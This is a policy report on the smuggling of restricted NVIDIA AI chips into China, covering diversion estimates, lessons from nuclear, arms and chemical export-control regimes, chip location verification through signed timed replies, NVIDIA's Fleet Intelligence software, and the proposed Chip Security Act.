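Part of the evidence comes from 132 online listings for restricted chips, which CNAS (2025) found on three Chinese marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of individual cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". The total could be too high, because two brokers can advertise the same servers and a seller can advertise chips he only hopes to obtain, but it could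 also leave out chips that companies smuggle for their own use and have no reason to advertise.

Epoch AI's newer estimate covers 2024 and 2025. Its median is 660,000 diverted H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. U.S. officials approved nearly twice that many chips for Chinese companies in six months.

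Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it listed alleged diversions from court cases and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The median of this first estimate was about 530,000.

The second estimate starts with the Chinese grey market. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for chips that never passed through these sellers, which gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI repeated both calculations many times with different plausible values and averaged the results, giving more weight to the estimate based on alleged diversions.

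Much of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists have probably found between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with 25% as its central guess. If they have found 100,000 chips, the total is 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and a million at 10%. Epoch AI based its central guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are sensible comparisons but weak evidence about server smuggling.

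Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power on the list. The list's total would shrink by about two-fifths if Megaspeed could show that it still has its 50,000 missing chips. It would grow if, as was later alleged, a network linked to the company moved about 240,000 chips.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide because multiplying two poorly known numbers compounds their uncertainty.

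Epoch AI also compares its results with those of CNAS and the publication ChinaTalk, whose median was 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. The three estimates are fairly close, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, such as agencies classifying goods differently or attributing them to different countries. Still, China does not prohibit the sale of these chips, so an importer there has less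 reason to lie than an exporter in Malaysia. At the server prices in the smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy 47,000 to 91,000 chips. That is well below Epoch AI's total, but it covers only one route.

NVIDIA has disputed that chips are being diverted more than it has disputed any particular estimate. In 2025 its chief executive said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Guilty pleas have since made that position untenable. It is still reasonable to question the estimates, because most of the chips on Epoch AI's list are counted from allegations that no court has tested. Reuters reports that NVIDIA's supporters also say it cannot keep track of every product after a sale. But the company has opposed a bill that would require it to report diversions, and those reports would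 help narrow the range of estimates.

The Texas case shows why admitted facts matter. The guilty pleas covered at least $160 million worth of chips, but Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China. At about $31,000 each, they would be worth $55 million. An estimate based on the value of the whole scheme would have been too high by a factor of about three.

### At what stage the chips disappeared

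Even with an exact count of diverted chips, BIS would not know where to send its inspectors. An H100 for sale in Shenzhen looks the same whether a shell company bought it with false papers, a forwarder rerouted it or a data centre sold it after installation. If most chips went to shell companies, BIS would do best to visit buyers before shipment. If most disappeared after installation, repeated inspections of data centres would be more useful.

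The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list both involve alleged removal after delivery, but the customer's false statements before export were just as important in the Super Micro case, because it allegedly never intended to keep most of the servers. Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, told Transformer that smugglers usually re-export chips from a country where a shell company or distributor has legally imported them. The seller would count those chips as delivered even though a customs officer might consider them still on their way to China.

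C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers' purchase records confirm that the chips were available in China, but a university may know only which dealer sold it the chips, not who supplied that dealer.

Serial numbers could supply some of the missing history. If investigators bought a few hundred chips on the grey market, NVIDIA and the server makers could look up who first bought each one and whether anyone had seen it running. A chip seen online in Malaysia in June must have left the country after that. If nobody had ever seen a chip online, investigators would have to start with the first buyer's delivery records. They would need to read the serial numbers stored in the chips rather than trust the labels.

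## How arms, nuclear and chemical controls time their checks

When a restricted chip is found in Shenzhen, investigators have to trace it back through whatever records its sellers kept. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because the exporting and importing governments usually both report a shipment to the IAEA, which compares the reports. Governments have also checked exported weapons and chemicals for decades. The nuclear, arms and chemical regimes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of timing, but their records show which deadlines people met and what happened when they missed them.

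### Who answers for nuclear material in transit

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires an exporting government to notify the agency of a planned shipment of nuclear material, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. By comparison, a U.S. exporter sending a server by air can file its export information two hours before departure.

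The duty to notify applies to shipments of more than one "effective kilogram", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to bomb grade. For plutonium, it is an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1%, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the duty begins above 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5%. Smaller shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter can't avoid giving notice by dividing a large order into small batches during that time. The owner of Earthmade allegedly shipped his servers in small batches.

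The notice identifies the material and its destination, where and when workers will pack it, and roughly when it will leave and arrive. Inspectors can then measure the material and seal the containers before departure. The importing government also notifies the agency, so inspectors can be present when the recipient unpacks the shipment. If the seal is still intact then, that is good evidence that nobody opened the container on the way. However, inspectors are not allowed to delay the shipment or the unpacking, so they miss the check if they arrive late.

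The exporter's notice must also state when the importing country will take responsibility for the material. The two governments choose this handover point, but the importer's responsibility must begin when the exporter's ends, and no later than the material's arrival at its destination. Suppose they agree that responsibility passes when a ship is unloaded on 10 May. The exporting country must account for a container that disappears before then, and the importing country for one that disappears afterwards. If each government had chosen its own date, the exporter's responsibility might have ended when the ship sailed in April, leaving nobody responsible for the container at sea. Countries along the route do not become responsible just because the ship passes through their waters.

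A fixed handover point ensures that one government is always responsible for the material, but that government may still not know where it is. The model agreement therefore also requires a special report, without delay, if unusual circumstances suggest a loss, and it lists a significant delay in transit as one such circumstance. Under a similar rule, the server builder in the Kuala Lumpur example would have had to contact BIS because of the nine unexplained days, before anyone knew whether the server was missing.

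Material can be stolen in transit even when someone is responsible for it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, governments reported 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material between 1993 and 2025. Almost 55% took place during authorised transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70% in the past decade. The material is still missing in most of the transport cases. These figures include all kinds of radioactive sources, so they are a poor measure of how well the IAEA's transfer rules work. But they suggest that a chip exporter should not treat the journey between two checks as a minor risk.

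### Comparing the shipper's figures with the receiver's

When nuclear material arrives, the receiving plant first records the quantity the shipper reported. It then measures the material itself and reports any shipper-receiver difference, which is the shipper's figure minus its own. If the shipper reported 1,000 kilograms and the receiver measures 998, the difference is two kilograms, which may reflect only a slight mismatch between the two plants' instruments.

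The IAEA (2016) acknowledges that the receiver may measure nuclear material months or even years after delivery. Until then, the receiver's accounts use the shipper's figure, so the two sets of accounts will match even if some of the material is missing. Similarly, if a data centre copied serial numbers from an invoice into its inventory without opening the crates, the two records would match even if chips were missing.

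Small discrepancies can be more informative when added up. At one plant that processed highly enriched uranium, the gap between the accounts and the physical stock grew for several years instead of varying around zero. The IAEA, the national authority and the operator investigated and found that much of the gap came from nuclear material in waste that the plant had not measured. A slow theft would have looked similar at first.

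Counting chips is much easier than weighing uranium, because chips are whole units, with eight in a full server. In plants that handle only separate items, the IAEA generally expects no unexplained difference between the records and the physical count. A supplier could hold data centres to the same standard and ask about even one missing chip.

The IAEA also compares governments' reports of shipments with other governments' reports of receipts, a process called transit matching. According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), the agency received about 500,000 reports of domestic and foreign transfers a year. Its software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones, and staff had to examine the rest.

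Most unmatched transfers are probably not diversions. A receiver may rename a batch or combine two shipments, and one government may write the batch name in Cyrillic while the other uses Latin letters. Countries with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, so a shipper may report a transfer that the receiver does not. Each of these can cause a false alarm that someone has to resolve, and false alarms would make a real diversion harder to notice.

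The process is also slow. A government has 30 days from the end of the month in which its stock changes to report the change, so a shipment on 1 March need not be reported until 30 April. The agency then sends governments lists of unmatched imports every quarter and fuller statements twice a year. Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving cases open for "months, years, or even decades", because older cases are harder to resolve.

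When nuclear material goes to a country where the IAEA will not inspect it, the recipient government must instead confirm the transfer within three months of taking responsibility for the material. Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics*, call prompt and accurate confirmation a key safeguard for American nuclear exports, which have exceeded 380,000 metric tons since the mid-1950s. Chip exporters should adopt the same requirement with a shorter deadline, because three months would be too slow for AI servers.

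Chip controls should also avoid the IAEA's problems with matching records. If the exporter lists eight chips by serial number and the data centre confirms one server by the number on its case, a computer cannot tell that the two records describe the same delivery. BIS could require both parties to use the numbers stored in the chips, which would cost little if the exporter supplied the list in a standard file.

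### Checking weapons before and after delivery

The U.S. State Department checks commercial arms exports under a programme called Blue Lantern. Officials can check a foreign buyer before issuing a licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. A check between the licence and the shipment would be especially useful for AI servers. By then the buyer should have leased a building and chosen a freight forwarder, which it may not have done when the exporter applied, and the government can still stop the goods.

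In fiscal year 2022, the department started 305 checks in more than 60 countries and closed 226, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. It rated 67 of those, or 30%, unfavourable, for reasons including inconsistencies in the licence application and foreign companies that did not respond. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the unfavourable share rose to more than a third in fiscal year 2024 and fell to less than a third in 2025.

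These percentages do not measure how often weapons go missing, because a company can receive an unfavourable rating before anything has shipped. They also combine checks made at different times, so they do not show which timing works best.

The Defense Department monitors weapons that the government itself supplies. For the most sensitive items, including some portable missiles and night-vision devices, staff normally have 90 days after delivery to do a first inventory by serial number, which they must then repeat regularly.

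Many inventories missed that deadline during the war in Ukraine. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), as of 2 June 2023 inventories were late for about $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion worth of these items, or 59%. Reuters reports that this share had fallen by 27 percentage points since February, which implies that it had been about 86%.

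The inspector general blamed a shortage of American staff at the supply hubs and in Ukraine, limits on their travel, and the lack, until December 2022, of a procedure for counting weapons in a war zone. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff and expanded its monitoring. The new procedure seems to have helped too, but because these changes happened at the same time, it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

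A late inventory does not mean that someone stole the weapon, and the inspector general did not examine whether any had been diverted. Soldiers may also fire a missile before anyone has counted it. Used or destroyed weapons are hard enough to tell from stolen ones that the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024) deals only with that problem. The same problem arises when an operator reports missing chips as burned out.

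Ukraine had strong reasons to cooperate because it wanted more American weapons, but most of the inventories were still late. A 90-day deadline for chips would probably fail in the same way if BIS had too few people to meet it. Even so, auditors can measure how often officials miss a deadline. BIS sets no limit on the age of the shipments it checks, and GAO found that the Commerce Department did not have enough data on the timeliness of its firearms monitoring.

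Officials can also be slow to act on what they learn. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign governments in February 2025. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, but for most of the known incidents it could not show that it had decided whether they met the legal criteria for reporting. GAO also found that the State Department had not shared its findings with the American officials abroad who could have prevented repeat incidents. The Intercept reports that staff overseas told GAO they used "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to pass on.

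A clear trigger would leave less to judgment. BIS could, for example, require a supplier to report any server it could not locate within two days, and pause further deliveries until someone found it. A few reports would result from clerical mistakes, but a pause of several days does much less harm than another shipment to a smuggler.

### Certificates of arrival and European inspections

Some exporting governments ask for a delivery verification certificate, in which an authority in the importing country, often customs, confirms that the goods have arrived. The importer sends it to the exporter, who passes it to the agency that issued the licence. The United States and its allies used these certificates during the Cold War to keep Western technology from reaching the Soviet bloc through third countries.

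A certificate is better evidence than the consignee's receipt because the buyer does not write it. The smugglers in the Texas case would have had to forge one or bribe an official to support their alleged claims about customers in Taiwan and Thailand. But a certificate would have done little to stop the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which the servers reached the stated customer first. Customs officers may also certify a sealed crate without looking inside.

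A buyer can break a promise not to pass on weapons without being discovered for years. Switzerland sold hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004. The Emirates had promised not to pass them on but gave some to Jordan, and in 2012 Swiss grenades from those sales turned up in Syria. Switzerland began requiring some buyers to accept inspections after delivery. Germany decided in 2015 to try a similar system for small arms and made its first inspection in India in 2017.

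The early German inspections found the weapons in place. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only a few inspections and a government planning to resell its rifles might refuse to sign a contract that allows inspections. Such a refusal would be useful to know about before shipment.

### When both chemical declarations are honest

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare their trade in chemicals that have civilian uses but could also help make weapons. The treaty sorts these chemicals into schedules, and for those in Schedules 2 and 3, governments report total imports and exports for the previous calendar year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* explains that a transfer discrepancy occurs when the importing and exporting countries'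 totals for a chemical do not match.

Two honest governments can easily report different annual totals for the same trade. If 100 tonnes leave a port on 28 December 2025 and arrive on 10 January 2026, the exporter counts them in 2025 and the importer in 2026. If nothing else differs, the exporter's total is 100 tonnes higher than the importer's in the first year and 100 tonnes lower in the second. Adding the two years together would remove the discrepancy, but a shipment that never arrived would leave a gap of 100 tonnes even in a total covering several years.

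Governments may also disagree about what counts as trade. If a chemical spends a month in a duty-free zone on its way to a third country, one government could report an import and then an export, while another treats it as transit and leaves it out. Unlike the discrepancy from a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, this one can recur every year without canceling out.

According to the WTO, the treaty's members had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant, and in 2008 they adopted common guidance to reduce mismatches. For these declarations, the guidance defines both terms by physical movement across a border and excludes transit. The members evidently thought that differing definitions caused a meaningful part of the problem. The guidance did not eliminate the mismatches, since OPCW (2025) still has a section on transfer discrepancies.

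Annual totals also arrive late. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* shows that Britain submitted its declaration for 2023 on 19 March 2024, within the international deadline. A shipment on 2 January 2023 could therefore have gone unreported to the OPCW for more than 14 months. Other governments may take longer. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the status of declarations for both years as of 31 March 2026. Two trading partners' totals can't be compared until both have filed.

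The delay may be tolerable for a chemical that factories use by the thousand tonnes, where the OPCW mainly wants to understand the pattern of trade, but it would be far too long for AI servers. BIS's monthly reports involve a shorter delay, but they could cause the same confusion if BIS ever compared them with data centres' own declarations. A server shipped on 30 December would appear in the supplier's December report and the data centre's January inventory. Reporting each shipment under its own number would avoid this, because an official could see that a particular server had left the supplier but not yet reached the data centre.

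### Would the same rules work for chips?

The number of chips is less of an obstacle than it seems. At the recent rate of U.S. approvals for Chinese companies, about 225,000 servers a year would need tracking. Even if each server were shipped separately, there would be fewer than half as many transfers as the IAEA already handles. A worldwide system would have many more records, but computers can compare serial numbers quickly, and the main expense would be visiting the servers.

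Private ownership is a much bigger difference. In the nuclear system, a government answers for the material and will still exist when the IAEA asks about a missing container. A chip exporter might hand responsibility to a shell company that nobody could later find, even though the records would show an unbroken chain of responsible parties.

An exporter could deal with this by remaining responsible until an independent party confirmed that the servers were installed. The licence can determine who must report a lost crate to BIS, while the sales contract determines who pays for it. Suppliers would object that they no longer own the goods by then and cannot control what the buyer does, but they could use their own carrier or engineers and charge for the service. The arrangement would burden a small reseller more than NVIDIA.

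The nuclear rules also depend on importing countries that have agreed to inspections. U.S. export controls are not backed by a comparable treaty, and Singapore maintains that it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral rules. BIS could offer easier licensing to importing governments that confirm deliveries, since under the November rule it already considers a country's cooperation when reviewing licence applications. A government that wanted its data-centre industry to grow would have a reason to accept, although it might be reluctant to report a valuable local company.

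Resale is harder to track. Nuclear plants report transfers both within a country and across borders, and most of those reports match automatically, so a tracking system can work even when holders change often. But the plants are licensed and the authorities know where they are, whereas anyone with enough money can buy a used server. BIS could allow resale only to registered buyers who accepted the same reporting duties, but honest owners would get a lower price because fewer people could bid. Smugglers would ignore the rule, so the register would mainly help investigators find the last owner who had complied.

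Weapons are a closer match for chips in some ways, since they also carry serial numbers and can be resold without further processing. But weapons buyers are often governments that will need spare parts and more ammunition from the same supplier, so they have a reason to cooperate. A cloud company that wants each new generation of NVIDIA chips has a similar reason, but a smuggler who needs only one delivery doesn't.

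None of these regimes has had to deal with remote use on the scale of cloud computing. Someone who wants to use plutonium in a bomb has to move it, so inspectors can detect the theft by counting containers. Customers can rent servers without moving them, so inspectors cannot learn who is renting them from a count.

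## Tests of chips that report their own identity and location

An AI chip that is switched on and connected to the internet can reply to a request with a signed message. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, which gives its rough location. The exchange is quick and automatic, so officials could repeat it every day, far more often than they could visit. To check a container of plutonium, by contrast, an inspector has to travel to it or leave a camera beside it.

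### How a chip answers a challenge

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which stays inside the chip, and a mathematically linked public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate containing the public key, so anyone can confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret key, but can't produce one.

Suppose BIS wants to check one of the eight chips in the Bangkok server. BIS's computer picks a long random number and sends it to the server, where the ordinary processor, the CPU, passes it to the AI chip. The CPU handles this because most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, as *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an anonymous technical outline, explains. The chip signs the number along with a record of its firmware, and the CPU sends the reply back. BIS's computer then checks the signature against the certificate.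 It can also check online whether anyone has revoked the certificate, a step included in *Confidential compute attestation overview*, a guide to NVIDIA chips by the cloud company io.net.

Without the random number, an operator could record one reply, sell the chip and send the recording every time BIS asked. Because the number is new each time, a valid reply shows that the secret key was used after BIS sent its request. It doesn't verify the other seven chips in the server, which each have to sign separately. It also doesn't show where the chip is, since the same signature could come from Bangkok or Shenzhen.

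Companies already use this feature for other purposes, such as checking a rented machine before sending it confidential data or, potentially, model weights. Intel (2026) lists NVIDIA's H100 and B200 among the chips its checking service supports.

A signed reply would have been useful in the Super Micro case, where the replicas allegedly carried copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first screen by serial number, then confirm the result by requesting a signature from a powered-on chip.

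### From time to distance

To locate the chip, the verifier needs a *landmark*, a server at a known location that sends the challenge and times the reply. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most five milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip must be within about 1,500 km of the landmark. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

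| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit at the usual speed in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Part of the delay is processing time. If the chip needs at least two milliseconds to sign, only eight remain for travel, and the limits shrink to 1,200 km and 800 km. The verifier should subtract only the time that the chip can't avoid. Subtracting one millisecond too many makes the limit 150 km too small at the speed of light, or 100 km in fibre.

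Whether these limits are tight enough depends on how far the landmark is from China. The nearest part of China is a little over 800 km from Bangkok, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark there doesn't rule out China. A reply within five milliseconds would rule it out even if the signal travelled at the speed of light, and a chip in the same city should usually manage that. From Singapore, even the Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds is enough to rule out China. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within the limits of all of them.

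The landmark has to time the signed reply, because a computer in Bangkok could answer an ordinary ping on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. A fresh signature can only be made where the secret key is, so the challenge has to travel there and back. The operator can forward the messages through Bangkok, but the extra distance to Shenzhen delays the reply and makes the chip look farther away.

A delay before replying or a congested network has the same effect. An operator can add so much delay that the chip could be anywhere on Earth, but the reply then provides no evidence that the chip is in Thailand. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a wide range of possible locations could alert regulators.

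Attackers cannot make messages travel faster than light, but practical systems often use tighter limits based on how long messages normally take. An operator with an unusually direct private connection could beat the normal time and make a chip look closer than it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, acknowledges this weakness. Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that attackers can only add delay, never reduce it, which is true only of the speed-of-light limit. Officials should use that limit to rule out China wherever they have a landmark close enough, and treat the tighter estimates as leads.

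Location checks based on signal travel time give no protection if someone copies the secret key out of the chip, because a computer in Bangkok could then sign while the chip worked in Shenzhen. They also give no protection if someone takes over a landmark and reports false times. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's key is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove. But a smuggler may have the chip for years, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warns that manufacturers do not typically design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

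### Network noise and false alarms

Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so each landmark should measure several times and keep the shortest result. *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives 20 measurements as typical. It also proposes setting the tighter distance limits so that they hold for about 95% of known cases. If ten landmarks were each independently wrong the other 5% of the time, about 40% of chips that report their true location would fall outside at least one landmark's limit. The system therefore needs a way to discard a result that conflicts with the others.

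A landmark's registered location can also be wrong. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud machine in which one of the 169 landmarks that responded recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered location. The paper attributes this to an error in the registered location, which the other results were enough to expose.

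False alarms could quickly overwhelm BIS. If it checked 100,000 chips a day and one compliant chip in 1,000 failed the test, it would get 100 false alerts a day. In less than three weeks, these would outnumber the 1,840 end-use checks it made worldwide in fiscal year 2025. Chips in one building share a connection, so many alerts would come from the same few sites, and BIS could need far fewer visits. It could also wait for several failures over a day or two before responding, which would still leave time to act on a diversion that takes 14 days.

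### Demonstrations and independent tests

The most frequently cited demonstration used NVIDIA's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it a successful prototype of a "rudimentary version" of the method. Transformer reports that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a verification network could rent much of what it needs. Neither account gives the number of chips, the distances or the size of the errors. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but it doesn't show how often the system would place a chip in the wrong country.

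The published accuracy figures come from studies that did not involve AI chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a European study with a median error below 100 km, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 computers, and similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. Almost half of the errors could still exceed 100 km. According to the outline, internet providers in less developed regions may route domestic traffic through other countries, so results from Europe may not hold in Southeast Asia. IAPS gives a much wider range for delay-based methods, about 10 km to 1,000 km.

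The cloud-machine test is closer to the real task, though small. It compared the measured times with the true site and 11 decoy data-centre locations around the world. The true site passed and nine decoys failed, so the test would not have caught an operator who falsely claimed to be at either of the other two. More landmarks near those two might have ruled them out.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel tested a possible defence against copied keys, which is to recognise each chip by its hardware characteristics. The method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is promising, but small tests can't show whether two chips among a million would look alike, or whether a chip would still match its own record after three years of heavy use.

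None of these tests shows how a complete system would perform against a determined operator. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test this. Lucid would build the equipment, and a government-funded institute would choose the attacks without telling Lucid what they are. The institute would try to fake attestations, and the system would have to detect GPUs moved without permission. The plan requires negative results to be published. Such a test would provide much stronger evidence than another demonstration in which everyone cooperates.

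*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is an independent assessment done on paper. It compares location methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favours a central system of timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET concludes that this would help enforcement, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention.

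### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has built its own location software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional update that the company had demonstrated privately by December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software measured the delay in communication with NVIDIA's servers and was about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Such services may identify the right country but not the right city.

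The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A data-centre operator installs a program that reads information such as temperature, power use and faults, and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence is free. Operators therefore have a reason to install it even if they don't care about export controls.

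In early November 2026, NVIDIA began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software remained voluntary for everyone else, and NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every user. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol, although companies that already had many chips would be the most important to check.

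On 30 November, NVIDIA went further and announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. It also promised physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, and that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That may be fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported.

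Coverage is also a poor guide to the quality of the evidence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not said when the new duty starts or how it will establish location during audits. The software works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers signed attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. For an H100, NVIDIA may have to rely on unsigned data from a computer that the operator controls. This seems to be a limit of the software, since Intel's service can already check signatures from an H100.

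NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the results. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the reporting servers. NVIDIA would still have to supply the certificates and firmware, but it would no longer decide which alerts to pass on.

### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald say the same study put the cost at under $1 million for firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The annual range matches Transformer's figures of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, and would add up to $12.5 million to $62.5 million over five years. The lower IAPS total may assume a much smaller network, perhaps one that only has to show that chips are outside China.

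Even the higher estimate is small compared with the price of the chips. If the network checked 500,000 chips, it would cost $5 to $25 per chip each year, while a chip in the smuggling cases cost about $31,000. But without investigators to follow them up, the alerts would achieve little, and these figures leave out the investigators' salaries and travel, which could easily cost more than the landmarks.

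### Silence before installation and after removal

Chips can report their identity and location only when they are installed, powered and online, so other measures, such as seals, are needed during shipping.

A deadline for the first reply could at least limit how long a supplier waits before investigating a chip that hasn't replied. In the Super Micro case, the large diversion allegedly ended in mid-May 2025. If the supplier had required a signed reply from each chip within 60 days of delivery, the last of these servers would have been overdue by mid-July, about a month before the audit. That would have been too late to recover them, but early enough to stop the orders that allegedly followed the audit. An honest buyer could also miss the deadline because its building had no electricity yet, so the supplier could send someone to check whether the crates were there.

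Once chips are online, this method can detect smuggling much faster than visits. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A single location check during the inspection would have misled inspectors by correctly placing the chips in Malaysia. Daily checks would have shown that the chips stopped replying on the day the smuggler unplugged them, perhaps almost two weeks before they were running again in China.

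The system would probably seldom show a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, because its new owner could block the messages. Officials would mostly see chips stop reporting, and they would have to decide which cases to investigate. A failed chip, a network fault and a diversion can look the same at first. A sudden diversion of 2,000 chips would be easier to spot than a slow one, because that many chips are unlikely to break on the same day.

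Moves create a similar problem. According to Tom's Hardware, the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre terminated its contract in April 2026. A company that loses its building has a legitimate reason to switch off its servers and move them. BIS could require the company to report the new address before the move and to provide signed replies from there within a fixed number of days.

Someone also has to know which chips should be online. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". That doesn't account for chips that Megaspeed bought but never deployed. CSET proposes that one organisation keep track of each chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. With such a register, investigators could trace a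 missing reply to a particular owner and address.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use afterwards. The industry would have 180 days after enactment to comply.

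The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, but with a longer deadline. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to one year to impose the requirement. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, a 180-day deadline would fall on 18 June 2027 and a one-year deadline on 20 December 2027.

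A year should be enough for a first version of the system on NVIDIA's recent chips, though other manufacturers may need longer. Critics called 180 days unrealistic because a major change to a chip's design usually takes two to three years, but NVIDIA's chips already contain the keys. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the system could be ready in as little as six months, and Fleet Intelligence makes that estimate more credible.

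The committee's text also lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including a timed signal from the chip and a periodic audit or inventory at the approved destination. Data centres that keep their machines offline for security need the second option. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. The inspection games showed that this objection is sound.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as one option. If Commerce accepted a manager's signed statement alone, the law would add one more promise to the many exporters already collect. The committee's text calls for "reliable verification", so Commerce would have good grounds to demand more.

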